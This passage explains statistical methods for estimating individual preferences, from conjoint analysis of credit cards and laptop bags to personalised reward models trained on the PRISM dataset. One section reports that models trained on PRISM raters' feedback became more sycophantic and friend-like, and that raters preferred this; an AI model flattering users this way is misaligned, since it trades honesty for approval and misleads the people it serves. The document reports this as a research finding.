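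The test suited latent classes because treating everyone in a group as identical introduced little error. True part-worths had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 within a group, compared with 1.1 across all consumers. Allenby and colleagues report that dozens of studies, by contrast, favour a continuous distribution. True part-worths had a range of 3.2, and latent classes missed more than a third of it because each estimate is a weighted average of the classes and cannot go beyond the most extreme one. A researcher who wants good predictions on average could use either method, but one looking for unusual customers, as the bank was, has a reason to prefer hierarchical Bayes.

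The choice between Bayesian and classical statistics makes less difference. Huber and Train also estimated individual tastes in the electricity data with a classical method. They fitted the population distribution by maximum simulated likelihood, drew many sets of tastes from it, and averaged them, weighting each set by how well it fit one household's choices. For each taste, the correlation between these estimates and the Bayesian ones was at least 0.975, and both methods predicted the same final choice for more than 96% of households. The classical method makes it easier to try distributions other than the normal, but it slows down more as tastes are added.

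*Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017) repeated the comparison on six more datasets. The two methods again gave similar results, though the results were less similar when each person had made only one choice. Preference datasets with one comparison per rater resemble that case.

### When the population is not a bell curve

As in the electricity study, a normal distribution can imply tastes that few people have. The credit card estimates imply that about 14% of customers would prefer a high annual fee to a low one, and about 5% would prefer a high interest rate to a low one. A few customers may have misunderstood a question, but most of these preferences are probably an artifact of the normal distribution. A curve wide enough to include the customers who most dislike fees and interest must also extend past zero, to customers who like them.

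A more serious problem arises when a minority has quite different tastes from everyone else. Suppose 90% of people value a feature at +1 and 10% at −2. A normal distribution matched to this population has a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.81. The table shows the estimate for someone in the minority whose own answers correctly suggest −2. The last column uses the true two-group distribution as the prior.

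| Sampling variance | Estimate with a normal population | Estimate with the true two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.51 | −1.73 |
| 0.25 | −1.36 | −2.00 |

With few answers, the normal model estimates that this person slightly likes something they dislike. Knowing the true shape of the population barely helps, because the answers are too noisy to show which group the person belongs to. With a moderate number of answers, knowing the shape helps a lot. Shrinkage still reduces the average error across the population, but much of the remaining error is in the estimates for people in the minority. For a reward model, these could be the users personalisation was meant to help.

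One remedy is to replace the single bell curve with a mixture of several. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar, 2017) found that such mixtures worked poorly when questionnaires were short or people within a group were very similar. The researcher has to choose priors for the population's parameters, and those priors affect how strongly the model shrinks each estimate. The paper's alternative method sorts people into groups, then shrinks each person's estimate towards their group. It sets the groups and the amount of shrinkage by testing predictions on answers left out of the fit, and it predicted well in simulations and on three real datasets.

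Setting the amount of shrinkage is also a problem with a single bell curve. In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation* (2007), Evgeniou and colleagues shrank estimates towards one population mean without relying on priors chosen by the researcher. Overall, their method was more accurate than standard hierarchical Bayes.

### A language model's guess at the population

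Hierarchical Bayes needs other people's answers, which don't exist for a new product. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used a language model to supply the missing prior. For most products, they gave Qwen3-32B a short description of a person and asked how much that person would pay for each feature. For the credit cards, whose real rates and fees are secret, the model instead rated each level from −100 to +100 against a baseline. The researchers converted the replies into average part-worths, put a normal distribution of fixed width around them, and updated it by Bayes' theorem as the person made choices.

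They tested this on seven datasets, including the bank's, with 100 people from each. Without data on any of a person's choices, the language model's prior predicted 62.7% of the credit card choices correctly, compared with 51.0% for a prior with no information and 74.5% for hierarchical Bayes fitted to the other 846 customers.

Arcanjo and colleagues measured how much the prior helped by fitting hierarchical Bayes to surveys of increasing size and finding the size at which it outperformed the language model. They measured both accuracy and log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes.

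| Dataset | Surveyed people the prior was worth, by log-loss | By accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 12 | 4 |
| Swiss rail travel | 10 | 6 |
| London travel | 18 | fewer than 6 |
| Cars, United States | 7 | fewer than 2 |
| Cars, China | 6 | 3 |
| Electric cars | 18 | fewer than 3 |
| Beer | 38 | 65 |

The prior usually looks better by log-loss, partly because hierarchical Bayes can be badly overconfident when it learns from only a few people. Still, a survey of about 40 people matched or beat the language model on every dataset except beer, where matching it on accuracy took about 65 people.

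The credit card figure may overstate how well the language model guesses. The data come with a free statistics package, as RDocumentation's *Bank Card Conjoint Data* shows, and Allenby and colleagues published the average part-worths, so the model may have seen both in training. But Arcanjo and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model might guess better.

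Most of the prior's value came from general knowledge about the product. Adding a description of the individual customer lowered accuracy on the credit card data from 65.9% to 62.7%. The language model's uncertainty estimates were also poor. In the Swiss rail data, the researchers had to widen its stated ranges about 16-fold before the prior learned from new choices as quickly as one with a fixed width.

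A survey also shows which tastes go together, and this mattered most once a person had started making choices. After 11 credit card choices, the language model's prior predicted 70.9% of the remaining choices correctly, compared with 77.9% for a hierarchical Bayes prior. Keeping the language model's averages but taking the covariances from the survey raised accuracy to 77.5%.

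## 1,500 raters with different tastes: the PRISM dataset

To estimate one person's tastes, a developer needs to know which choices that person made. Many public preference datasets don't record this. *PEARL* (2026) notes that Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, for example, list a chosen and a rejected answer but not the rater. Without knowing who made each choice, a developer cannot tell whether conflicting choices come from raters who waver or from raters who firmly disagree with one another.

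PRISM, the source of the exchange about South Africa's president, does record which rater gave each score. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Each participant completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then held up to six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at every later turn. The dataset contains 68,371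 scored answers, each linked to a code for the rater.

The participants disagreed widely. *PEARL* averages each rater's scores for each language model, and these averages have a standard deviation of more than 13 points across raters, even for the model that divided people least. In the US sample, people chose the most popular model only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others picked at random.

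Unlike respondents in a conjoint survey, PRISM's raters wrote their own requests. Someone who asked harder questions may have received worse answers, and would then look like a harsher judge. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) needed several people's opinions of the same answers, so it had to add simulated ratings to PRISM. PRISM also has little data on each rater. *EXACT* (2026) counts about 19.5 comparisons per rater on average, and only about 10 for some. The bank's customers gave nearly as many answers each, but the bank study had only 14 part-worths to estimate per customer, while a reward model may use thousands of features.

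### Different tastes or different noise

Two raters may choose differently because they want different things, or because one of them chooses less consistently. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 that logit models confound the two, because each fitted weight combines a person's taste with scale, which reflects how consistently they choose.

Suppose three raters compare answers that differ in accuracy and brevity. The careful rater and the hurried rater have the same tastes, but the hurried rater's choices are twice as noisy. The third rater is as consistent as the careful one but has different tastes.

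| Rater | Fitted weight on accuracy | Fitted weight on brevity | Picks the more accurate answer | Picks the briefer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| Hurried, same tastes | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 62% |
| Different tastes | 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

Each of the last two columns is for pairs that differ only in that column's quality. On the accuracy pairs alone, the hurried rater looks the same as the rater with different tastes. They differ in the ratio between their weights, which is 2 to 1 for the hurried rater, as it is for the careful one, and 1 to 1 for the rater with different tastes.

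To run Swait and Louviere's test, a researcher fits a model in which two groups share the same taste weights, except for one multiplier that scales them all. If this model fits about as well as a separate model for each group, the groups probably differ only in noise.

Personalisation can help when raters have different tastes, but not when some are only noisier than others. A noisier rater still prefers the same answers, so a personal reward model would rank them the same way. Raters may also use the rating scale differently, with one giving 60 to an answer that another likes equally and gives 85. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are harder to compare between people than rankings would be.

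### Correcting for harsh and generous raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for how each PRISM rater uses the slider. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a straight line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward + offset

A rater's offset is the rating they give to an answer with a reward of zero, and their slope is the number of points they add for each unit of reward. Raj then shrank every slope and offset towards the population average. The table shows the root mean squared error on held-out ratings from 1,394 raters.

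| Method | Error in rating points |
|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without adjustment | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines, shrunk towards the average | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line to all raters. Adjusting only each rater's offset reduced it by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slope reduced it by 0.7%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers. The improvement therefore comes mostly from estimating how high or low each person's ratings tend to be, which reveals little about what they like.

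The adjustment left the share of pairs ranked correctly at 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope never reverses the order of two answers. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1. For a generous rater with an offset of 70 and a slope of 3, the predicted ratings are 76 and 73. For a harsh rater with an offset of 30 and a slope of 12, they are 54 and 42. The first answer has the higher predicted rating for both raters. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but the measured accuracy still did not change. An adjustment with a positive slope also cannot change which answer best-of-N selects.

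The method also needs ratings, because in a comparison the offset adds the same amount to both answers and cancels. Raj derived a formula that uses a small pilot to forecast the improvement. Its forecasts were accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four sets of ratings. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordinal preferences, the forecast improvement was 18%, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

Developers who do collect ratings need only a few from each person. The shrunk lines predicted better than the shared line once each rater had given five ratings, but worse at about three. Separate lines took 20 ratings per rater to match the shared line. Shrinkage still made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and Raj recommends checking whether those raters come disproportionately from minority groups.

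### Linking noise to a rater's background

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model the noise in people's choices directly. They adapt a model from consumer research in which everyone shares the same tastes but has a different scale:

U(answer) = scale(rater's background) × reward(answer) + noise

Doubling every scale and halving every reward would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed one coefficient in the scale and estimated the rest. They derived 42,306 comparisons from the scores in PRISM's opening turns and fitted the reward and the scale together.

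The scale was higher for older raters. Compared with the baseline group, the coefficient was 0.19 for ages 35 to 44, 0.25 for ages 45 to 54 and 0.28 for ages 55 to 64. The coefficient was 0.20 for people somewhat familiar with language models, but only 0.01 for fluent English speakers. Liu and colleagues interpret a higher scale as greater rationality or expertise.

That interpretation assumes that everyone wants the same thing. If they don't, the model treats different tastes as noise, which is the opposite of the mistake in the earlier example. Suppose most raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, while a small group has weights of 1 and 2 and chooses just as consistently. In half the pairs, one answer is both more accurate and briefer. In the other half, each answer has one advantage. If the model fits the small group's choices using the majority's reward, the best-fitting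 scale for the group is about 0.53, compared with 1 for the majority. The group's members would look almost twice as noisy as everyone else, even though they differ only in giving more weight to brevity and less to accuracy.

The estimates are probably also less certain than they look. The 95% confidence interval for ages 45 to 54 is only 0.247 to 0.257. The calculation treats every comparison as independent, but the same person often contributed many of them, and four scores for a single request can produce six comparisons.

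### Giving each rater a personal reward

Modeling the tastes themselves could change which answer ranks first. The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model for each person, but this has the same problem as separate regressions in conjoint analysis. *EXACT* tested this approach on 10 PRISM raters with about 20 comparisons each. Accuracy was 55%, 59% and 50% with three different base models, compared with 50% for guessing.

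Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, reduce the number of unknowns by learning a few reward components that all raters share. Each rater has a weight on each component:

reward for rater u = w₁(u) × R₁(answer) + w₂(u) × R₂(answer) + …

The weights correspond to part-worths in conjoint analysis, but the researchers learn the features along with the weights instead of designing them. For a new rater, they keep the components fixed and estimate only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a whole reward model.

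They compared this low-rank method with two others that learn a vector of numbers for each rater. In variational preference learning (VPL), a neural network converts a rater's past comparisons into a vector, which the reward model receives as an extra input. This vector resembles the individual estimates from hierarchical Bayes, but the network produces it in one step instead of thousands of rounds of sampling. The other method, PAL, represents each rater as a weighted average of a few typical raters, much as a latent class model averages the tastes of its classes.

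One test used comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 40 paid workers. The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaged over workers whose data trained the shared components and new workers.

| Reward model | 100 training comparisons per worker | 150 training comparisons per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| VPL | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| PAL | 64.5% | 64.1% |
| Low-rank (LoRe) | 65.6% | 66.5% |

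Bose and colleagues reported a much larger gain on PRISM, from 62.5% with a pooled model to 71.0%, although each rater supplied only about four training examples. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) traces the high accuracies to a formatting bug. The published code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could be accurate just by detecting the brackets. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code, accuracy was about 98% with the bug and 59% without it, no better than the pretrained reward model they started from. They did not repeat the Reddit test.

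They also built their own version, which splits each rater's weights into a population average and a personal deviation. A penalty on large deviations shrinks each rater's weights towards the average, as in the convex optimisation method for conjoint data. Setting every deviation to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

The individual deviations did not reliably improve accuracy on either PRISM or Community Alignment, another dataset that records raters' identities. On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. This was also true for people with at least 250 comparisons, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adapting the model to a new person from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The shared part improved accuracy by about 3 points over the pretrained reward model.

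Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could find personal tastes when they existed. They removed the raters' existing preference along one direction in the PRISM data and gave two groups opposite preferences along it. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But the planted preference was strong, so the method may have missed weaker tastes. It would also have missed tastes that the pretrained model's features do not capture.

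### Mixtures of reward models

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use several complete reward functions, each meant to represent a different group:

P(A over B) = sum over groups k of share(k) × σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B))

This is a latent class model with a reward function for each class, but the class shares depend on the request. It also averages over the classes separately for each comparison and does not use rater identities, so it cannot learn from one person's repeated choices as the household electricity models did.

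A second stage adjusts the shares to a particular context, such as a user's instructions. It multiplies each group's share by exp(−loss / τ), then rescales the shares to sum to one. The loss is the negative log of the probability of the observed choice under the group's reward function, and τ controls how quickly the shares change. When τ is 1, this is Bayes' theorem, which a latent class model uses to infer a person's class.

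Shen and colleagues prove that if groups differ, a single Bradley-Terry model has some error that no reward function can remove. They report that the mixture outperformed their baselines on benchmarks with several criteria. These results do not show that the mixture can find groups of people. Two of the training datasets combined judgements made on separate criteria, so a reward function could specialise in one criterion without representing anyone's overall taste.

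### The same raters, two years later

Predicting old choices is only an indirect test of personalisation. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the original raters in 2025 to talk to models trained on their earlier feedback. Each rater compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the second on all PRISM raters' pooled preferences, and the third on the same data with a learned vector for each rater. The fourth was a standard Llama with a description of the rater in its prompt.

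| Model | Chosen after one answer | Rating compared with standard Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with personal vectors | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Standard Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Llama with a personal description | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled training accounted for three-quarters of the improvement in ratings. The personal vectors added another statistically significant 1.5 points. But after whole conversations, raters did not rank either trained model first significantly more often than the other.

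Changing tastes are unlikely to explain why the personal vectors added so little. When raters were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Noise probably explains more, because no reward model can perfectly predict the choices of people who are inconsistent. Raters both scored and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and they ranked their highest-scored model first only 69% of the time.

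Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users instead, and the gains can be much larger. In one of Bose and colleagues' tests, the low-rank method raised accuracy from 86% to 94%. But each simulated user's preferences were a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is the structure the method assumes. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o read each returning rater's conversations and played the part of that rater, but it identified the rater's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better.

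### What age, gender and country predict

Demographics explained little about how PRISM's raters used the slider. This is discouraging for developers who want to personalise answers from demographics instead of collecting comparisons from each user. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, gender, region and education. After correction for the number of tests, only gender had a significant effect. It explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets, and none of the six explained the slopes.

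Slider use differs from taste, but describing people by their demographics also worked poorly in *PRISM-X*. Returning raters gave models an average of 52 points when the prompt contained only the rater's demographics, and 59 when it also summarised the rater's past preferences and conversations. They gave the model with learned vectors 65. Part of the gap comes from the prompted models' shorter answers, since every extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied the odds that a rater chose it by 1.57.

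Averages for large groups do differ. In the original PRISM data, one Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Kirk and colleagues caution that rankings also vary considerably between random samples of 100 people. Even a real difference between continents may be small compared with the differences between people on the same continent. The same was true of men and women in the credit card study.

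### Reasons not to personalise

Personalising a reward model can damage abilities that every user needs. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' preferences. On two datasets, the model predicted those preferences better but judged safety and reasoning substantially worse. On a third, where users mostly agreed, neither ability changed much. A developer could limit this damage by personalising only style, but the training method would have to keep style separate from accuracy and safety.

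People may also prefer answers that are bad for them. In *PRISM-X*, the two models trained on PRISM were more sycophantic than the others and more likely to act like a friend, and raters preferred both tendencies. Pooled training has this problem too, so avoiding personal rewards would not solve it.

The returning raters found it much more acceptable for a system to learn from preferences they stated or ratings they gave (average acceptability 74 out of 100) than to infer their tastes from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles (53 out of 100).

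A shared reward model can instead represent how much people disagree. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) trains the model to leave larger gaps between scores when simulated raters agree and smaller gaps when they disagree. The method needs no information about individual users. On a tiny sample of 25 pairs from PRISM, it raised the correlation between the model's predictions and human estimates of the population's preferences from 0.47 to 0.66.

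Some decisions, such as the rules for moderating a forum, have to be the same for everyone. For these cases, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes using personal reward models as a jury. Each model ranks the possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because adding near-duplicate answers does not split their supporters' votes. The developer can inspect the votes and change the rule, whereas pooled training combines people's preferences without showing how. But a jury is useful only if its members represent real differences between people, and Eldagla and colleagues could not reliably recover such differences from PRISM.

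## Laptop bags: choosing the next question from the last answer

PRISM's raters judged about 20 pairs each, and nobody picked those pairs for what they would reveal. When people answer so few questions, it matters which ones a researcher asks. Market researchers have used software to choose questions for each respondent since the late 1970s. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2003), Toubia, Simester and colleagues introduced a new way to choose them. They tested it on people who answered questions about laptop bags and then chose a real one.

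The bags cost $70 or $100 and varied in nine other two-level features, such as size, colour and whether the bag had a handle. Each question showed two bags, and respondents stated which they preferred and by how much. The researchers randomly assigned people to different questionnaires. Eighty-eight people answered a fixed set of questions that varied the features independently. Another 80 answered questions selected by Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a commercial program from Sawtooth Software. Others answered questions selected by the new "polyhedral" method.

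The estimates depended heavily on the kind of questionnaire. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) gives the average values after 16 questions.

| Feature | Value from fixed questions | Value from ACA questions |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | $15.54 | $27.91 |
| Colour | $15.39 | $25.03 |
| Logo | $13.49 | $9.26 |
| Holder for a handheld organiser | $5.21 | −$1.29 |
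| Size | $4.04 | $19.20 |

A manufacturer who could add a handle for $20 would add it based on the ACA figures but not based on the others. Some of the difference is chance, since each group had fewer than 100 people, but Hauser and Toubia argue that ACA's way of choosing questions also distorts the estimates.

In the bag study, the polyhedral method chose almost all of the questions, and they led to significantly better predictions than ACA's questions did. In a separate test by Orme and King, the polyhedral method chose only a third of the questions and ACA chose the rest, and this mixture did no better than ACA alone. Hauser and Toubia, who report both results, helped invent the polyhedral method.

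### Cutting down the possibilities

ACA first asks people to rate how much each feature matters to them. It then shows pairs of products that should be almost equally attractive to that person, because an easy choice would only confirm what the researcher already knew. It updates its estimates after every answer. ACA accounted for 37% of Sawtooth's sales in 2001, and its rule for selecting questions had not changed since the company wrote it for the Apple II.

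The polyhedral method starts from the part-worths a person could have. Suppose a shopper could value a handle at anything from $0 to $40 and a logo at anything from $0 to $10. Each combination is a point in a rectangle 40 wide and 10 high. We offer the shopper a plain bag, or the same bag with a handle for $20 more. If the shopper chooses the bag with the handle, the handle must be worth at least $20 to them, and only the right half of the rectangle remains. With more features, the rectangle becomes a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and each answer rules out part of it.

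A slice through the middle removes the most area on average. If all values were equally likely and we had asked $36 for the handle, the shopper would refuse 90% of the time, leaving 90% of the rectangle, and accept 10% of the time, leaving 10%. The expected remainder is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, compared with 50% for a question at $20. Offering the logo for $5 would also halve the area, but the handle could still be worth anything from $0 to $40. The method therefore cuts across the longest direction, where the researcher knows least.

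Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, adapted the method to questions in which people simply choose a product. For two products it works as follows:

1. Find the centre of the remaining region, and fit an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around it to find the longest axis.
2. Find the two points where this axis meets the edge of the region. Each point is a set of part-worths the person might have.
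3. For each point, design the product that someone with those part-worths would like best. Both products must fit a budget that makes them about equally attractive to someone at the centre.
4. Show the two products, and keep the part of the region that agrees with the choice.

With four products, the method uses the two longest axes. In the bag study, people also stated how much they preferred one bag, so each answer gave an equation. An equation reduces the region's dimension by one, while a choice only cuts the region in two.

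The two products are tied for someone whose preferences are at the centre, but few people are exactly there. A shopper who values the handle at $35 can easily decide whether to pay $20 for it. The question is ideal because the researcher is unsure how the shopper will answer, yet the shopper finds it easy.

### Allowing for mistakes

If the shopper picks the wrong product by accident, the method discards the region that contains their true part-worths and can never return to it. Such mistakes are common. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice pick the same option only 75–85% of the time.

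Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, keep some weight on the part of the region that an answer would otherwise rule out. If people pick their true favourite of four products 70% of the time, then after one answer the method puts 60% of its weight on the quarter of the region that agrees with the answer and spreads the other 40% over the whole region. That quarter then has a probability of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, matching the rate at which people pick their favourite. After several answers, the method has a weighted region for every subset of answers that might be correct. Sixteen answers have 65,536 subsets, so the software uses only the heaviest ones it can process in one second.

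The researchers simulated people who answered eight questions about products with four features. They estimated the part-worths with hierarchical Bayes for every method of choosing questions. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average size of a part-worth.

| Simulated people | Random questions | One questionnaire tuned on a pretest | Original polyhedral | Polyhedral with mistakes and a prior |
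|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, very different tastes | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Noisy, similar tastes | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Consistent, very different tastes | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Consistent, similar tastes | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Adapting the questions to each person helped most when people chose consistently and had very different tastes. When tastes were similar, giving everyone the same well-designed questionnaire worked almost as well. The simulation made the last two methods, which used earlier data, look better than they should, because it gave the tuned questionnaire the true average tastes and the final method roughly the true distribution of tastes.

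The same paper describes the first test of whether choice-based polyhedral questions predict what people choose. The researchers asked 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand about corks, screw caps and other wine features, then had them rank six cases of wine as possible prizes. They describe the method's results only as promising.

Other researchers have also tried to make adaptive questions less sensitive to mistakes. *Eliciting consumer preferences using robust adaptive choice questionnaires* uses a machine learning technique that penalises extreme estimates. Its questions outperformed earlier ones in most cases, both in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 people. Sauré and Vielma (2019), in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, replace the polyhedron with a bell curve over part-worths, whose regions of equal probability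 are ellipsoids. A bell curve is quick to update, whereas a full Bayesian update after each answer usually requires integrals that are too slow for choosing questions well. The bell curve also never rules out any values, so later answers can outweigh a mistaken one.

### When a near-tie is a good question

ACA, the polyhedral method and some recent methods for reward models all favour near-ties. We can test this rule with the choice formula. Suppose two answers differ only in accuracy, by an amount d, and we want to estimate the weight w that raters give to accuracy. The probability that a rater picks the more accurate answer is p = σ(w × d).

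An answer's effect on the estimate depends on the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w. That slope is d × (1 − p) if the rater picks the more accurate answer and −d × p otherwise. Its average is zero at the true weight, and its variance is

information = d² × p × (1 − p)

The variance of the estimated weight after n such comparisons is roughly 1 / (n × information). The table assumes a true weight of 1, and its last column gives the number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1.

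| Difference d | Probability p | Information | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.09 | 1,130 |

The rule of comparing evenly matched answers is wrong when there is only one feature. Evenly matched answers are then identical, so the rater picks at random whatever the feature's weight is. The most informative comparison is one where the rater picks the better answer 92% of the time, because the occasional choice of the worse answer shows how large the weight is relative to the noise.

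However, this optimum depends heavily on the assumed weight. If the true weight were 2 instead of 1, a difference of 2.4 would give only 0.05 units of information, because upsets would almost never happen. Careless answers also make lopsided comparisons less useful. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information at a difference of 4 falls from 0.28 to 0.07 and the best difference is about 2. A developer who is unsure of the weight or of how carefully raters answer should choose closer comparisons than the formula suggests.

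Near-ties become much more useful when answers have large, offsetting differences in several features, because the rater must trade one quality against another. Suppose accuracy and brevity both have a weight of 1, and one answer is better by 3 in accuracy and the other by 3 in brevity. The answers are tied, but the outcome depends on 3 times the difference between the two weights. The information about that difference is 3² × 0.25, or 2.25, five times the maximum for a single feature.

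But even these ties don't show the scale of the weights. If both weights were 5, the rater would still choose each answer half the time. A questionnaire made up only of ties can show how much brevity is worth relative to accuracy, but not how much either is worth relative to the noise. Reinforcement learning needs the scale too. Toubia and colleagues note in their 2007 paper that choice questions are most informative when they are nearly, but not perfectly, balanced.

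The case for ties is even weaker when people state how much they prefer one product, as in ACA, because the information no longer contains the factor p × (1 − p), which is highest at a tie. It depends only on the size and variety of the differences between the products, and perfect ties still leave one combination of part-worths unmeasured. In Hauser and Toubia's simulations, ACA's questions were 26.5% less efficient than a fixed set. Harder questions didn't make people answer more carefully either. In the bag study, the estimated response error was 16% larger for ACA's questions than for the fixed ones.

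### Bias from adaptive questions

Hauser and Toubia also claim, more controversially, that ACA makes part-worths look too large. Suppose, for example, that a handle is worth 12 points to a respondent and a logo is worth 10. We first ask the respondent to compare a bag that has only the handle with one that has only the logo. The correct answer is 2 points in favour of the handle, but the respondent is equally likely to report 4 points too many or 4 too few. We then ask them to compare whichever feature seems less valuable from that answer with no feature at all, since that is the closest comparison left. We assume they answer this second question without error.

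| First answer | Second question is about | Estimate for handle | Estimate for logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Logo | 16 | 10 |
| −2 | Handle | 12 | 14 |
| Average | | 14 | 12 |
| True value | | 12 | 10 |

Both averages are 2 points too high, a proportionally larger error for the less valuable feature. If the second question had always been about the logo, both averages would have been correct. The bias arises because the error in the first answer determines which feature we measure directly and also inflates the estimate for the other one. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

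In a simulation, 1,000 identical respondents each answered 20 ACA questions. ACA overestimated a part-worth of 10 by 18% and a part-worth of 100 by 12%. Price had a fairly small part-worth, so its effect was among the most exaggerated, which made a feature worth $150 appear to be worth only $142. The bias disappeared when the researchers stopped favoring near-ties, and also when they kept ACA's questions but drew new errors for the answers. They found no such bias in polyhedral choice questions.

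Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that this bias can be ignored once the data are in. They appeal to the likelihood principle, which holds that everything the data reveal about the part-worths is in the likelihood. For an adaptive questionnaire, the likelihood is a product over questions t:

P(answer t | question t, part-worths) × P(question t | earlier answers)

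The software picks the next question using only the answers it has recorded, so the second factor doesn't depend on the part-worths once we know those answers. This factor multiplies the likelihood of every set of part-worths by the same number, so it can't change which set fits best. The analyst can therefore treat the questions as if someone had fixed them in advance.

Both sides are right, because they describe different things. In the first row of the example, the possible values for the handle are 12 and 20, and a Bayesian who considered them equally likely would also estimate 16. Under the likelihood principle, this is a reasonable reading of those answers, but the estimates would not necessarily average 12 if we repeated the survey with the same respondent. If the prior accurately reflects the population, the true values of people with an estimate of 14 would average 14, although estimates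 for people with particular tastes could still be too high or too low.

The principle does require the analyst to use all the answers, including those that determined later questions. Suppose half of all shoppers value the handle at 20 points and the logo at 10, and the other half do the reverse. If everyone answers without error, the second question always concerns the feature that the shopper values less, so every answer to it is 10. An analyst who looked only at those answers would conclude that each feature is worth 10 points on average, when the true average is 15. Including the first answers corrects this, because they show that each shopper values the other feature 10 points more.

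Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, give two conditions for ignoring the problem: the first questions must not depend on the person's tastes in ways that the data leave out, and the analyst must use all the data. They also found that when the first condition failed, the bias shrank as people made more choices. Hauser and Toubia's hierarchical Bayes analysis of the bag data used only the paired comparisons and left out the initial ratings that ACA had used to choose them. In the later wine study, Toubia and Hauser used people's initial ratings both to choose the questions and to estimate the part-worths, and cited Liu, Otter and Allenby's argument as the reason.

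The same conditions apply to reward models. A developer who uses early comparisons to select later ones should train on both. If the developer publishes only the later ones, others who train on them can get biased rewards and have no way to detect the bias.

### Selecting pairs for a reward model

A reward model often computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its last layer, so the information formula carries over. The squared difference d² becomes a matrix that records how two answers differ in every pair of features. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) multiplies each matrix by p × (1 − p) and adds up the results over all the comparisons in a batch. Its preferred criterion, D-optimality, picks the batch whose total has the largest determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights, which is also the goal of the polyhedral method.

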